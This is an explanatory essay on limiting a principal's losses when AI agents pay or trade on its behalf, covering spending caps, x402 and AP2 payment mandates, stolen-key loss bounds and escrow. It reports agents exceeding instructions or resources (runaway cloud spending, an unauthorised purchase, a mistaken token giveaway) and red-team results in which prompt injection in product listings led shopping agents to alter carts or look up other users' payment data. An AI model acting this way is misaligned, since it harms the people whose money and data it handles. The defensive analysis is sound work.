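# Limiting what a principal can lose when an AI agent transacts on its behalf

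## What it means to limit a principal's loss to a stated stake

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions with economic effect, such as paying, trading or accepting terms. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, whose assets are at risk. The counterparty is the other side of a deal, which may be a person, a firm or another agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines the field by the power to create or discharge obligations, so the field includes a simple script that can move money out of a wallet but not a fluent customer-service bot that cannot commit its owner to anything.

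Before handing over a task, a principal can state the largest loss it accepts, called the stake. Limiting the loss to the stake means building the transaction so that the principal provably loses no more than that amount, whatever the agent or the counterparty does. Whether this is possible depends at least as much on payment systems, contracts and cryptography as on AI.

### Why a reliable agent is not enough

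Developers train agents to follow instructions and test them before release, which makes bad actions less likely but doesn't limit how much one can cost. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going badly wrong on each task, and each failure costs $50,000. Over a thousand tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Training that makes failures ten times rarer lowers that chance to about 10%, but each failure still costs $50,000.

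That figure has a real counterpart. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial-services company had set an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. No attacker was involved, but the agent came across a corrupted empty value and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then went into a loop of attempted repairs, making more than 15,000 paid calls to outside software in under an hour.

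In other cases there is an attacker. Prompt injection is text that redirects an agent that reads it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) defines the indirect form as malicious instructions that arrive in third-party content, such as a web page or an email, rather than in the user's request. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) warns that one poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent against the organisation that runs it. A shopping agent has to read what sellers write, so its principal cannot keep it away from third-party content.

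Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Trust* that no training procedure can remove the risk of failure, because the output of language models is inherently random. They therefore base their Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for escrow, collateral and insurance, on guarantees rather than reliability. Randomness is probably not the main problem, since a fully deterministic agent could fail just as badly on an untested input. Their more important observation is that the user must often give the agent access to funds, code or credentials before anyone can check the result, and from then on the possible loss has little to do with the price of the service.

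The economists Jensen and Meckling used "residual loss" to mean the value that delegation destroys even after the principal has paid for monitoring and the agent has given its assurances. They were writing about managers and shareholders, whose interests differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an artificial agent produces residual loss even without a conflict of interest, as when it is told to resolve support tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. A cap on the loss therefore has to hold whether the agent is hostile or obedient but mistaken.

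### The target, stated exactly

Let V be the principal's net position in dollars: its money and other assets, less its debts, with a deduction for any other harm it has suffered. V₀ is the position before the agent starts and V₁ the position once every consequence of the task has come due. The loss is the fall between them:

L = V₀ − V₁

For a given design, meaning a particular arrangement of accounts, credentials and contracts, L depends on the agent's behaviour a, the counterparties' behaviour c and outside events e. The design meets the target for a stake s if

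max L(a, c, e) ≤ s, taken over every possible a and over every pair (c, e) in E,

where E is the set of counterparty behaviours and events that the stated assumptions allow.

That maximum places no restriction on the agent's behaviour, but it does restrict the world outside the agent. Guarantees that hold whatever the agent does are possible for at least some properties. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent's action only after checking a mathematical proof that the action respects agreed constraints. The paper proves that the constraints hold for every agent, including malicious ones. A designer who restricts the outside world enough can make almost any scheme pass. For example, paying in advance is safe if E excludes dishonest sellers.

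A bound therefore means little without its trusted base, which is the software, institutions and assumptions the guarantee depends on. In the system of Ciliberto and colleagues, the trusted base consists of a small proof-checking program, the software that confines the agent, and the descriptions of what each tool does, but not the agent itself. For a prepaid card, the trusted base would be the card issuer, its software, and the assumption that the agent has no other way to pay.

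The maximum also covers the whole task. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a fixed ceiling on the consequence of any single action an agent takes without human sign-off, however confident the agent is, but notes that this does not limit the total. Under a ceiling of $50 per purchase, an agent can make a hundred purchases of $49 and spend $4,900. Stakes also add up across tasks, so ten tasks with a stake of $500 each put $5,000 at risk.

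*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on chains of agents that delegate work to one another, defines a related concept called the "maximal blast radius". This is the set of resources within an agent's permissions whose individual damage scores do not exceed the agent's remaining damage budget. The organisation assigns each score, from 0 to 1, when it deploys the system. A bound on scores limits losses in dollars only if someone has correctly converted the scores into dollars. The definition of L has the same problem with harms that have no market price. For example, a leaked customer list makes a firm worse off, but there is no agreed figure for how much.

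Limiting a principal's loss to a stated stake does not guarantee that the principal gets anything of value. A firm that sets a stake of $500, loses all of it and receives nothing is still within the limit. An agent with no access to anything meets a stake of zero but is useless. The hard part is keeping the maximum possible loss low while giving the agent enough authority to do the job.

### A $500 task and three kinds of bound

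Suppose a small firm wants to train an image classifier. It gives its agent a stake of $500 to rent computing time and buy a labelled dataset, a set of pictures each marked with the correct answer. The dataset costs about $300, and the seller is a stranger the agent finds online. The computing time comes from a cloud provider that charges by use and bills afterwards.

The firm might seek a spending bound, which guarantees that no more than a given amount leaves its accounts, regardless of what it gets in return. It might also seek an exchange guarantee, under which it either receives what it specified or keeps or recovers what it offered. The target defined above is a total-loss bound, which holds only if the firm's whole position, including debts and other harms, worsens by no more than the stake. A product that offers one of the first two protections can easily be mistaken for one that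 offers the third.

A spending bound alone does not limit how much the firm can lose. Suppose the firm puts $500 on a prepaid card and gives the agent no other means of payment. The agent buys the dataset for $300, then opens a cloud account and rents far more machines than the job needs. At the end of the month, the agent has stayed within the spending bound, with $200 still on the card, but the firm owes the cloud provider $6,500.

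InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services account and a deadline for scanning a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five large servers with supporting equipment, then repeatedly ran its set-up script, which duplicated all of it. The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30. People who knew the network estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The customer owes money for this kind of usage as soon as it occurs, even if payment comes later, so a budget has to count commitments as well as payments.

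An exchange guarantee fails differently, because it does not protect the firm from buying things it doesn't need. Suppose the firm needs one dataset, but its agent buys ten at $300 each. Even if every dataset arrives exactly as specified, the firm has spent $3,000 and cannot resell any of them.

A spending bound would have stopped that, but even a spending bound and a guarantee of fair exchange together do not limit the total loss. Suppose the agent pays $300 and receives the right dataset, but instructions on the seller's page also lead it to upload the firm's customer records "for format matching". The payment is under the cap and the exchange is fair, but the loss of the records is not covered by either limit. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar case from a security test, in which no money moved. Mandiant's testers convinced a company's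 internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised exercise, and it copied sensitive code to an outside account they controlled on GitHub, a site the company had approved.

Losses of this sort may well be more common. The data-security company Cyera sorted 137 incidents in which agents damaged a system, lost money or took unauthorised actions. The text of its report, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, lists 65 under deletion and destruction of code and 19 under financial harm, while its chart gives 69 and 10. The incidents are not a representative sample of what agents do, and the discrepancy makes the figures less reliable, but deletion far outnumbers financial harm in both the text and the chart.

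A total-loss bound does not imply an exchange guarantee or a spending bound either. A total-loss bound of $500 allows the firm to pay $300 for an empty file, which an exchange guarantee forbids. It also allows the agent to spend $800 on something the firm can certainly return for a full refund, which a $500 spending bound forbids.

### Preventing a loss and paying for it afterwards

A design can keep the loss within the stake by preventing the harmful action or by arranging for someone to compensate the principal for it. With compensation R, the principal's net loss is L − R, so the bound holds only if R is at least L − s in every case the assumptions allow. The trusted base must then include the assumptions that whoever promised to pay has the money, will agree that the promise covers the event, and will pay before the shortfall causes further damage.

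In the cloud case, Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894, which spared the operator about $4,600. Nobody could have counted on that reduction in advance, so it did not cap the loss. Legal liability likewise gives the principal a claim only after the loss, worth what it can collect. Payment records offer even less protection, because they only help establish who should bear the loss. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) notes that records from Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what each participant saw if a transaction is disputed, but do not stop an agent from buying something its owner never approved.

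Compensation is the wrong remedy for some harms. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel agent's software that handles a family's passport and is allowed to send it only to the consulate. If a stranger gets a copy, compensating the family cannot get it back.

### Signatures, ledgers and the unit of account

Several of the strongest guarantees rely on cryptography. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact message, but not that the principal wanted the payment, and it may permit more than the signer intended. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) therefore examines what a signed payment object lets other people do. It proves that an object must limit the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution to stay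 within the principal's instructions.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly under fixed rules, so that no single operator can rewrite it. It records who holds which tokens, and holders transfer tokens by signing messages. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds or transfers tokens according to fixed rules. For example, it might release a payment when a certain file arrives, or return the payment if the file hasn't arrived by a deadline. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to keep its price equal to one unit of an ordinary currency, usually the US dollar.

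Programs of this kind count units. They can very reliably enforce "at most 500 tokens leave this account", but they cannot directly measure what a token is worth. In February 2026, a stranger on X asked a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde for a small donation, and the agent sent its whole holding of a novelty token, about 52.4 million units. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) valued the transfer at $441,788 and noted that the recipient sold part of it for about $40,000. Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) valued it at roughly $250,000 and reported that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as intended. The number of tokens lost is on record, but their dollar value depends on when they are priced and on whether anyone could have sold so many without driving the price down.

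For the firm with its $500 stake, whether it owns tokens or owes them matters more than which token it uses. If it buys 500 stablecoins for $500 and the issuer collapses, it loses at most $500, because a price cannot fall below zero. If the agent instead borrows tokens and has to return them later, the number of tokens owed is fixed, but their price can rise without limit, so the dollar value of the debt can too.

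### What could go wrong with the $500

The firm's task is about as plain as delegated purchases get. Even so, the ways to lose money on it, or to lose something else, are varied:

- The seller's server asks for $3,000 instead of $300 and the agent pays. *Hardening x402* (2026), a study of a protocol through which agents pay for web services in stablecoins, lists this among its threats, whether the price comes from an attack or a mistake.
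- The agent misplaces a decimal point, or confuses tokens with dollars.
- The seller takes the $300 and sends nothing.
- The seller sends a file of the right size and format in which a third of the labels are wrong, and the firm notices weeks later.
- Hidden text on a web page redirects the agent to another seller, or to another payment address.
- The agent signs a payment authorisation that is too loose, and someone uses it twice, or a month later. Software that restricts the agent's decisions is no help at this point: as *Signed but Unbound* (2026) observes, such tools do not address what a signed payment credential permits after it leaves the agent.
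- The rented machines go on running after the work is finished.
- The agent accepts terms that renew every year, or that oblige the firm to cover the seller's legal costs.
- The agent puts customers' personal details into the description field of a payment because the seller's server asked for them.
- A thief obtains the firm's cloud credentials. InfoQ describes a three-person agency, with a usual bill of $10 to $15 a month, that received a charge of $14,000 for a single day after attackers extracted its access keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the fraudulent bills from such thefts in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.
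- The dataset contains malicious code, or pictures that the seller had no right to sell.
- The protective machinery itself fails: a smart contract has a bug, a card issuer's limit does not apply to some class of charge, or transaction fees consume what the firm had set aside for computing.

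## Spending caps and restricted payment credentials

The firm with the $500 task can protect itself most directly by limiting what its agent can pay. The reliability of this spending bound depends mostly on who enforces it.

### Why an agent cannot enforce its own cap

The easiest way to cap spending is to state a limit in the agent's instructions, such as "spend no more than $500 in total". A well-trained agent will usually comply, but the instruction doesn't guarantee the limit. An agent with a credential that can pay $5,000 could still pay that much if it follows an injected instruction, misreads a price, or loses track of earlier purchases.

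In an example from Fortune, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders the shirt anyway. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and that standing permission still produces a valid access token, which the shop accepts. The company that runs the agent never passes on the instruction not to buy, so neither the shop nor the payment service can act on it.

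The cap therefore has to be enforced between the agent and the money, by something the agent cannot change. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, runs eight checks before the signing key can authorize a payment. They cover the size of each payment, the time of day, the permitted recipients, blockchains and operations, first payments, a minimum balance and overall budgets. A payment that fails any check goes to the owner for approval.

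Wang states that the guarantee is void if a compromised agent can call the signing function directly. The recommended design uses one isolated process to hold the key and run the checks. That process reads the recipient and amount from the payment itself rather than from the agent's description, and keeps its spending records where the agent cannot change them. Without those precautions, an agent could get a $5,000 payment approved by describing it as $50, or reset its spending total to zero.

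### Four ways to restrict the money

A prefunded wallet is an account that holds only what the agent may spend. The ledger enforces the cap by rejecting any transfer larger than the balance. This is probably the most robust of the four arrangements, since nobody has to configure a rule correctly and the cap holds however long a thief has the key. However, it holds only if the agent cannot borrow against the wallet or refill it. With automatic top-ups, a $500 wallet can lose $500 per refill. The initial balance also has to be small. Lobstar Wilde could give away its whole holding because all of it was in its wallet.

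A limited card number substitutes for the firm's real card number. The card issuer creates it for one purchase, one seller or a maximum amount, and enforces the limit when the seller asks it to approve a charge. A single-use number stops working after the first approved purchase, so it is of little use to anyone who later copies it. The firm's protection depends on the issuer's software and on the card network's rules about later adjustments.

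On a blockchain, the owner can instead use a smart account, an account that a smart contract controls. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key, a secondary key that can make payments only within limits that the contract enforces. The account can hold more than any one agent may spend, and several agents can draw on it.

These checks cost money to run. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni et al., 2026) measured the cost in gas, the unit a blockchain uses to measure and charge for computation. A plain token transfer used 34,313 units, while a session-key transfer with spending limits used 109,771, about 3.2 times as much. The difference hardly matters for a $300 dataset, but it may matter for an agent that makes thousands of ten-cent payments.

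The last arrangement is a mandate, a signed statement of how much the agent may spend, on what, with whom and until when. The companies that handle the payment compare each purchase with the mandate and refuse those that do not fit. Several parties share enforcement, so the cap holds only if those responsible for checking it do so.

### x402: limits on a single payment

x402 is a protocol for paying for web services in stablecoins. It takes its name from 402, the status code that web servers have long reserved for "payment required". An agent requests something, the server replies with a price and an address, and the agent sends the request again with a signed payment authorisation attached. The server usually passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for it. Cloudflare, which publishes a guide to the protocol, describes two operations: the facilitator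 confirms that the authorisation is valid before the server delivers, and it submits the payment to the blockchain. It never holds the money.

According to documentation from the custody company Fireblocks, the signed message in the most common form contains the payer, the recipient, the amount, the earliest and latest time of payment, and a nonce, a number that prevents anyone from using the same authorisation twice. It therefore limits all three things that *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* found a payment object must limit: the recipient, the amount and the time.

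How tightly an authorisation fixes the amount depends on the payment scheme. Under the "exact" scheme, the agent authorises a fixed sum. According to the technical description, *Exact Scheme*, the facilitator can send the money only to the address the server specified. Under the "upto" scheme, the agent authorises a maximum, and the server measures actual use and submits a charge at or below that maximum. Unused authorisations expire. Polygon, a blockchain project that supports the "upto" scheme, gives the example of a call to a language model, whose cost is unknown until the model has finished answering.

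The seller measures usage, so a careful principal should treat the whole authorised maximum as spent. If the agent authorises up to $5 for a call that should cost 40 cents, a dishonest seller can take $5. Ten such authorisations outstanding at once put $50 at risk.

Neither scheme caps the agent's total spending. An agent that can keep signing can keep paying until the wallet is empty or an outside control stops it. x402 can also draw on a smart account through delegated permissions, and the account's rules can then cap the total. The simplest solution for the firm is to use x402 with a wallet that holds only $500.

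### AP2: a mandate that several companies check

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works with both ordinary payment cards and x402. Google published it in 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026 (Aviv, Gandh et al., *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). The new version added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the user's authority into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and how. It goes to the merchant's payment processor, the card network if there is one, and the credential provider, the digital wallet or other service that supplies the card details. The user approves both mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model.

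If the user is present, they approve the finished purchase. If not, they sign "open" mandates containing constraints. The agent then finds something to buy and uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for that purchase. The merchant checks the purchase against the checkout constraints, and the credential provider checks it against the payment constraints before releasing any card details. These checks must run in ordinary code, and any constraint the checker does not recognise counts as a failure.

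According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a mandate can set a minimum and maximum amount, permitted payees, acceptable items, a date range, the number of repeat payments and a total budget for them. For the dataset, the firm could sign an open mandate for one payment of at most $300 to either of two named sellers, valid until Friday.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it instructs implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. According to AP2, checking the constraints keeps the worst-case financial effect of a manipulated agent "strictly bounded". The protection belongs in those checks, but they bound the loss only under more conditions than the phrase suggests.

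Constraints have an effect only if someone sets them. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* examined the two sample shopping agents that Google supplies with version 0.2. The agent for purchases with the user present creates mandates with no constraints, and the software treats an empty list of constraints as satisfied. The agent for purchases in the user's absence does set permitted payees and an amount range.

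An amount range limits each payment, but a budget works only if the checker also adds up earlier payments. If several agents share a budget, the checker needs one total for all of them. Suppose the firm's agent uses the same $300 mandate to sign two $300 purchases from different sellers at almost the same moment. The rules forbid the agent to do this. The credential provider, the network and the processor may reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to, and if none of them does, the firm pays $600.

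The security notes assign this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, presumably the language model. This may be a drafting error, because the implementation notes suggest having ordinary code check each mandate before the agent's key signs it. A firm that relies on AP2 to limit spending should make sure that ordinary code performs this check.

The documentation defines the limits of an amount range as whole numbers of cents, so one example gives a $200 limit as 20000. But another example for the same constraint gives a maximum of 100.50, which can only be dollars. A program that reads cents as dollars would turn a $200 cap into a $20,000 cap, and every signature on it would still be valid.

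### How much a stolen key can spend

Many caps apply per day or per month instead of to the whole task, so the total loss depends on how long the problem lasts. Xiang and colleagues prove an exact limit for AgentBank, their design for a bank run by smart contracts that lets agents spend from their owners' accounts. They note that smart accounts with equivalent spending rules enforce the same limit.

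Let l be the allowance per window and w the length of a window, for example $100 and one day. An attacker gains control of the agent's key at time t_c, and the owner's revocation takes effect at time t_r. Let B be the total amount available in the account in between, including any deposits the owner makes. Then

loss ≤ min( B, l × (⌈(t_r − t_c)/w⌉ + 1) ),

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number. Here "loss" means the money that leaves the account under that agent's mandate. The result also states that every payment goes to a recipient the owner has permitted, and that no other account loses money.

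The proof is by counting windows. The contract accepts at most l in each window, and it does not restore the allowance if a payment later fails. A period of length t_r − t_c can overlap at most ⌈(t_r − t_c)/w⌉ + 1 windows. Each payment has its own nonce, so nobody can submit it twice, and the contract never takes more than the account contains.

The "+ 1" is easy to overlook. With an allowance of $100 a day, a compromise that lasts one hour can cost $200, because the attacker may spend $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after. Longer compromises cost more:

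| Time until revocation | Days it can overlap | Largest loss at $100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | $200 |
| 2.5 days | 4 | $400 |
| 7 days | 8 | $800 |
| 30 days | 31 | $3,100 |

A daily allowance caps the total loss only if the firm also limits how long the key stays active or how much money the account holds. If the firm wants to lose at most $500 and is sure it can revoke the key within three days, it should set the allowance at no more than $125 a day, because a three-day period can overlap four daily windows. If it is not sure, it can deposit $500 and add nothing, which caps the loss at $500 however long the key stays active.

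An expiry date revokes a mandate without anyone having to remember to do it. A thief who steals a mandate valid for three days at $100 a day cannot take more than $400, even if the firm never notices the theft. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

A limit on each payment stops single large mistakes, though it does not lower the total that can be lost. If the seller's server requests $3,000 and the limit is $300, the payment fails. The limit also forces a thief to make more payments to take the same amount, which gives the owner more chances to notice.

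A list of permitted recipients also leaves the total unchanged, but it removes most of the reason to steal the key, because a thief can pay only people the owner has already approved. The thief still gains if one of them is an accomplice. The firm can't list its dataset seller beforehand, because the seller is a stranger the agent finds online. The firm would have to approve the seller when the agent finds it, which gives up some of the convenience of having an agent.

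### Revocation takes time

The formula counts the time until the revocation takes effect, which includes the time it takes someone to notice the problem and the time the order takes to reach whatever enforces the limit. In InfoQ's cloud case, the operator took a day to notice. Xiang and colleagues allow for attackers who delay or block transactions on the blockchain, so a thief may be able to keep spending even after the owner promptly orders a revocation.

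Revoking an agent's authority may not cancel payments it has signed but nobody has yet collected. AgentBank's contract checks whether the owner has revoked the mandate when someone submits a payment, so revocation cancels signed payments that have not been submitted. A seller who holds an x402 authorisation from an ordinary wallet can normally collect the payment until the authorisation expires, even after the owner switches off the agent. AP2 allows companies to cancel payment tokens they have already issued but does not require them to.

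A principal should therefore count signed authorisations as spent until they expire. The wait is trivial if the agent makes them valid for five minutes, but if it makes them valid for a month, the principal may think the problem is over while the authorisations can still be used.

### Card charges that exceed the approved amount

In a card payment, the seller first asks the issuer to approve an amount, then later submits the final charge. Spending limits on card numbers apply mainly at approval, and the final charge can be higher than the approved amount for ordinary reasons. Restaurants add tips, hotels add minibar charges, and car-hire firms add fuel or damage charges. Exchange rates can also change between approval and the final charge, and the issuer may add a fee for a foreign purchase.

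Some charges bypass the issuer's check. A terminal without a connection may accept a card and report the sale afterwards. When the issuer's computers are down, the card network can approve payments on the issuer's behalf, possibly without access to the amount left under a custom limit. These cases are rare in online shopping, but a guarantee about the maximum loss has to cover or explicitly exclude them.

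Renewals are more likely to affect an agent that buys software or data. If the firm's agent accepts a one-year licence that renews automatically, the seller can store the card details and charge $300 again a year later. A single-use card number should stop that charge, but a number with a monthly limit of $500 will let it through. Declining the charge does not end the contract, so the firm may still owe the money.

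Suppose the firm sets a $300 limit on a card number and buys the dataset for $300 from a foreign seller. A 3% fee brings the charge to $309. This excess is small, but the $300 limit does not cap it. Prepaid cards do not fully solve the problem, since card agreements commonly make the holder responsible for a negative balance. The loss is strictly capped only if the issuer agrees to absorb anything above the limit.

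AP2 does not change how card payments can be adjusted after authorisation. Its first version was built around "pull" payments such as cards, in which the seller collects the money, and Aviv and colleagues note that the protocol neither defines nor alters what the card network and the issuer do. A mandate can prove that the user authorised $300, but the card rules still govern later adjustments to that amount. An "exact" x402 payment, by contrast, has no later step in which the amount could increase.

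### What the security tests found

Researchers have tested both protocols, and most of the failures they found do not involve forged signatures. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* reports attacks on the unmodified AP2 sample software, using the Google models that the samples specify. The attacker was a seller who controlled only the text of product listings. The researchers tried three kinds of manipulation:

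- Instructions to look up another user's payment methods succeeded in 90% of trials.
- Instructions to alter the cart, for example by adding items or raising a price, succeeded in 56%.
- False claims about the products, such as that the cheaper item was discontinued and a more expensive one had replaced it, succeeded in 73.3%.

The researchers had refined the attacks' wording against the undefended software, so these rates apply to a determined seller rather than an average one. The rates also come from the sample agent that sets no constraints, so the attacks had no spending limit to break. The cryptography was not broken, but it gave no protection because the altered carts carried valid signatures.

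The same paper proposes a defence that ties each cart to the prices and quantities the agent was shown, and each card lookup to the current user's session. These checks blocked the first two kinds of attack without rejecting any legitimate purchases. They could not block the third, because the agent chose a product it was shown at the displayed price. False product claims misled all seventeen Google models in the study to some degree, but misled one model from another company only 1.2% of the time.

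An amount limit does not prevent that last manipulation either. If the firm permits payments up to $300, a seller can steer the firm's agent from a $180 dataset to a $290 one. The payment system does not block the purchase because it is within the limit, and the firm loses $110 compared with the better choice.

Aviv and colleagues looked more broadly, listing 48 threats to AP2 across five ways of setting it up and rating eight as high risk in at least one. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They assumed that attackers could not forge signatures, so the demonstrations mainly concern manipulation around the signed mandate. They rated reuse of a mandate just below high risk, but scored it as worse when several agents could use the same mandate at once, which is the double-payment problem again.

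*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) tested 15 x402 facilitators that together handle 99% of the protocol's transactions. It found 49 violations of security rules, which led to 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The most common ones let attackers obtain services without paying or run up the transaction fees that facilitators cover, which hurts other parties more than the buyer. Theft of funds was less frequent but did the most damage, and some of the busiest facilitators were vulnerable to it. In another class of attack, the buyer pays but receives nothing.

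*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) sent more than 25,000 payment requests through 48 test configurations and examined three software kits and four live services. It found 11 vulnerabilities. Its attacks included replaying payments, exploiting mismatches between payment and delivery, and manipulating which server an agent chooses.

None of this undermines the simplest cap, which is the wallet's balance. A facilitator can submit only transfers that the ledger accepts, and the ledger will not move more than a wallet contains. If the wallet holds $500, flaws in the layers above can cost the firm at most $500. Caps that depend on several companies checking a mandate can fail in more places, and the published tests give less reason for confidence in them.

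### The cost of idle money

Separate wallets are robust, but each must hold enough for its agent's busiest day, so most of the money sits unused. Xiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents belonging to 100 owners to estimate how much pooling could save. To meet demand on 99% of days, their pooled system, AgentBank, needed 52 to 77% less idle money than separate wallets.

The amount the pool needs depends on how often agents need money at the same time. When their demands were unrelated, the pool needed $23 for every $100 that separate wallets would need. When demands were fairly strongly correlated, it needed $48. The spending patterns were synthetic because most recorded x402 activity is artificial, so these figures show the likely size of the effect, not what a real firm would save.

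An owner can get part of the saving without a bank by letting agents share the owner's account, which reduced idle money by 23 to 46% with ten agents. AgentBank still saved 38 to 58% compared with a shared account, but the extra saving brings a new kind of risk.

AgentBank keeps part of the deposits in reserve and invests the rest, so an owner's balance is a claim on the bank, which may not be able to pay at once. Xiang and colleagues tested this by replaying a real event. After an attack on the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO on 18 April 2026, the money available for withdrawal from a large lending market fell from $534 million to less than $25,000 and stayed there for four days. In the replay, with owners withdrawing 10% of deposits, a bank with a 10% reserve failed to make 0.4% of payments by value. A 15% reserve prevented the failures, but when owners withdrew 25% of deposits, the bank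 needed a 30% reserve.

An actual investment loss is worse, because depositors have a reason to withdraw before everyone else. Suppose the bank loses 5% of its assets and keeps paying withdrawals in full. If half the deposits are withdrawn first, the remaining depositors recover 90% of their money, but if 90% are withdrawn first, the rest recover only half. Software withdraws much faster than people do. In the simulation, automated depositors emptied the reserve within 27 seconds of the loss becoming public.

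AgentBank's standard rule reduces every withdrawal proportionally, which would give everyone 95%, but only if the bank's accounts show the loss immediately. Human owners recovered 93.4% with a one-minute delay and 90.2% with a 30-minute delay.

The limit on losses from a stolen key does not cover losses on the bank's investments. If a firm keeps $5,000 in the bank and allows its agent $100 a day, the whole $5,000 still depends on those investments, and the firm could lose some of it even if the agent does nothing wrong. For a single $500 task, a separate wallet is almost certainly the better choice because the idle money costs so little. Pooling makes more sense for an owner with hundreds of agents.

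### What a cap still allows

An agent with a $500 wallet it cannot refill, a $300 limit on each payment and an approved seller can still spend the whole $500 on worthless purchases. Every payment is valid, and whether the firm can recover any of the money depends on the law and the seller.

Lowering the cap helps only up to a point, because the agent must be able to pay for what the firm wants. The dataset costs $300, so any cap that permits the purchase also permits losing $300 on it.

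## Escrow and the problem of judging delivery

The firm can get an exchange guarantee on the $300 purchase by using escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive and returns it if they don't.

In escrow, the firm deposits $300 with a holder that neither side controls, and the seller delivers the file. A judge, which may be a person or a program, decides whether the delivery meets the agreement. The holder then pays the seller or refunds the firm.

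An escrow contract can set a deadline after which the money goes to one side by default if someone stops responding. Which side gets it can matter as much as who judges disputes. OpenBazaar, an online marketplace without a central operator, at first used escrow contracts with no deadline. According to *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019), many buyers received their goods and never released the payment. Paying the seller by default solves that problem, but then a firm whose agent crashes pays for whatever arrived. Refunding the buyer by default protects the firm, but the seller then needs a way to prove delivery before the deadline.

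### Why two strangers need a third party

The firm and the seller could try to swap the file and the payment directly. In 1980, Even and Yacobi proved that no procedure can make such a swap fair if neither side trusts the other. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner outline the argument in *Fair Exchange*. Suppose a fair procedure exists, and that each item is useless until its last necessary message arrives. The procedure must end, so some message must be the last one the firm needs to have the file. A distrustful seller will send that message only if it already has the payment. But then, before sending it, the seller had the payment and the firm had no file. The seller could have stopped there, so the procedure was not fair. The same argument applies with the roles reversed.

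The proof does not establish how large the unfairness has to be. If the dataset can be split into 30 batches worth $10 each, the firm can pay for one at a time, and a seller who disappears takes at most $10. This works only for goods that are useful in pieces and that the buyer can check as they arrive.

A third party solves the problem because each side can hand over its item without trusting the other. The third party need not take part in every deal. In *A fair protocol for signing contracts*, the parties call a judge only if one of them cheats. Pagnia and colleagues list two properties that seem essential: the parties must know what procedure the third party follows, and it must eventually respond.

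A smart contract can have both properties, since anyone can read its code and the blockchain keeps running it. *Algebraic Zero Knowledge Contingent Payment*, by Gomez-Martinez, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, describes the blockchain as taking the trusted party's place in a weaker version of fair exchange. The firm still has to trust the blockchain and the contract's code. The contract can also use only data that reaches the ledger, so it cannot check whether a parcel arrived or whether a picture labelled "dog" actually shows a cat.

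### Who can release the money

In the simplest form of escrow, the buyer pays a human mediator, who later pays the seller or refunds the buyer. Silk Road, an illegal online marketplace, used a version of this. Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues point out in *Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies* that the mediator can keep the money, so the firm could lose $300 even if the seller is honest.

A two-of-three signature scheme removes that risk. The buyer, the seller and the mediator each hold a key, and any two of them can move the money. If the deal goes well, the buyer and seller sign together and the mediator does nothing. If they disagree, the mediator signs with whichever side it thinks is right.

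The mediator can still collude with the seller and award it the payment. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that no escrow scheme can prevent this, because the mediator's job is to rule for one side over the other's objection. The mediator can also refuse to rule until someone bribes it. One remedy is for the mediator to post a bond as large as the payment, which it can recover only with a secret number that the buyer and seller both know and withhold until it rules. But a seller who wants the mediator not to rule can give it the number privately.

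Another remedy is a panel of mediators. Each side picks the same number, both sides agree on one more, and the majority decides. If the others all favour whoever appointed them, the jointly chosen mediator decides the case.

A smart contract can hold the money and enforce deadlines without a mediator's signature, but it still needs a judge for anything that happens off the ledger. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, proposes calling an arbiter only when both sides are willing to bet on winning. The buyer puts the price x in escrow. If nothing arrives, the buyer disputes the deal by adding a wager λ. If the seller doesn't respond, the buyer gets back both x and λ. To contest the dispute, the seller must also wager λ. The winner then receives x + λ, and the other λ pays the arbiter. If the buyer never responds, the contract treats the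 goods as received.

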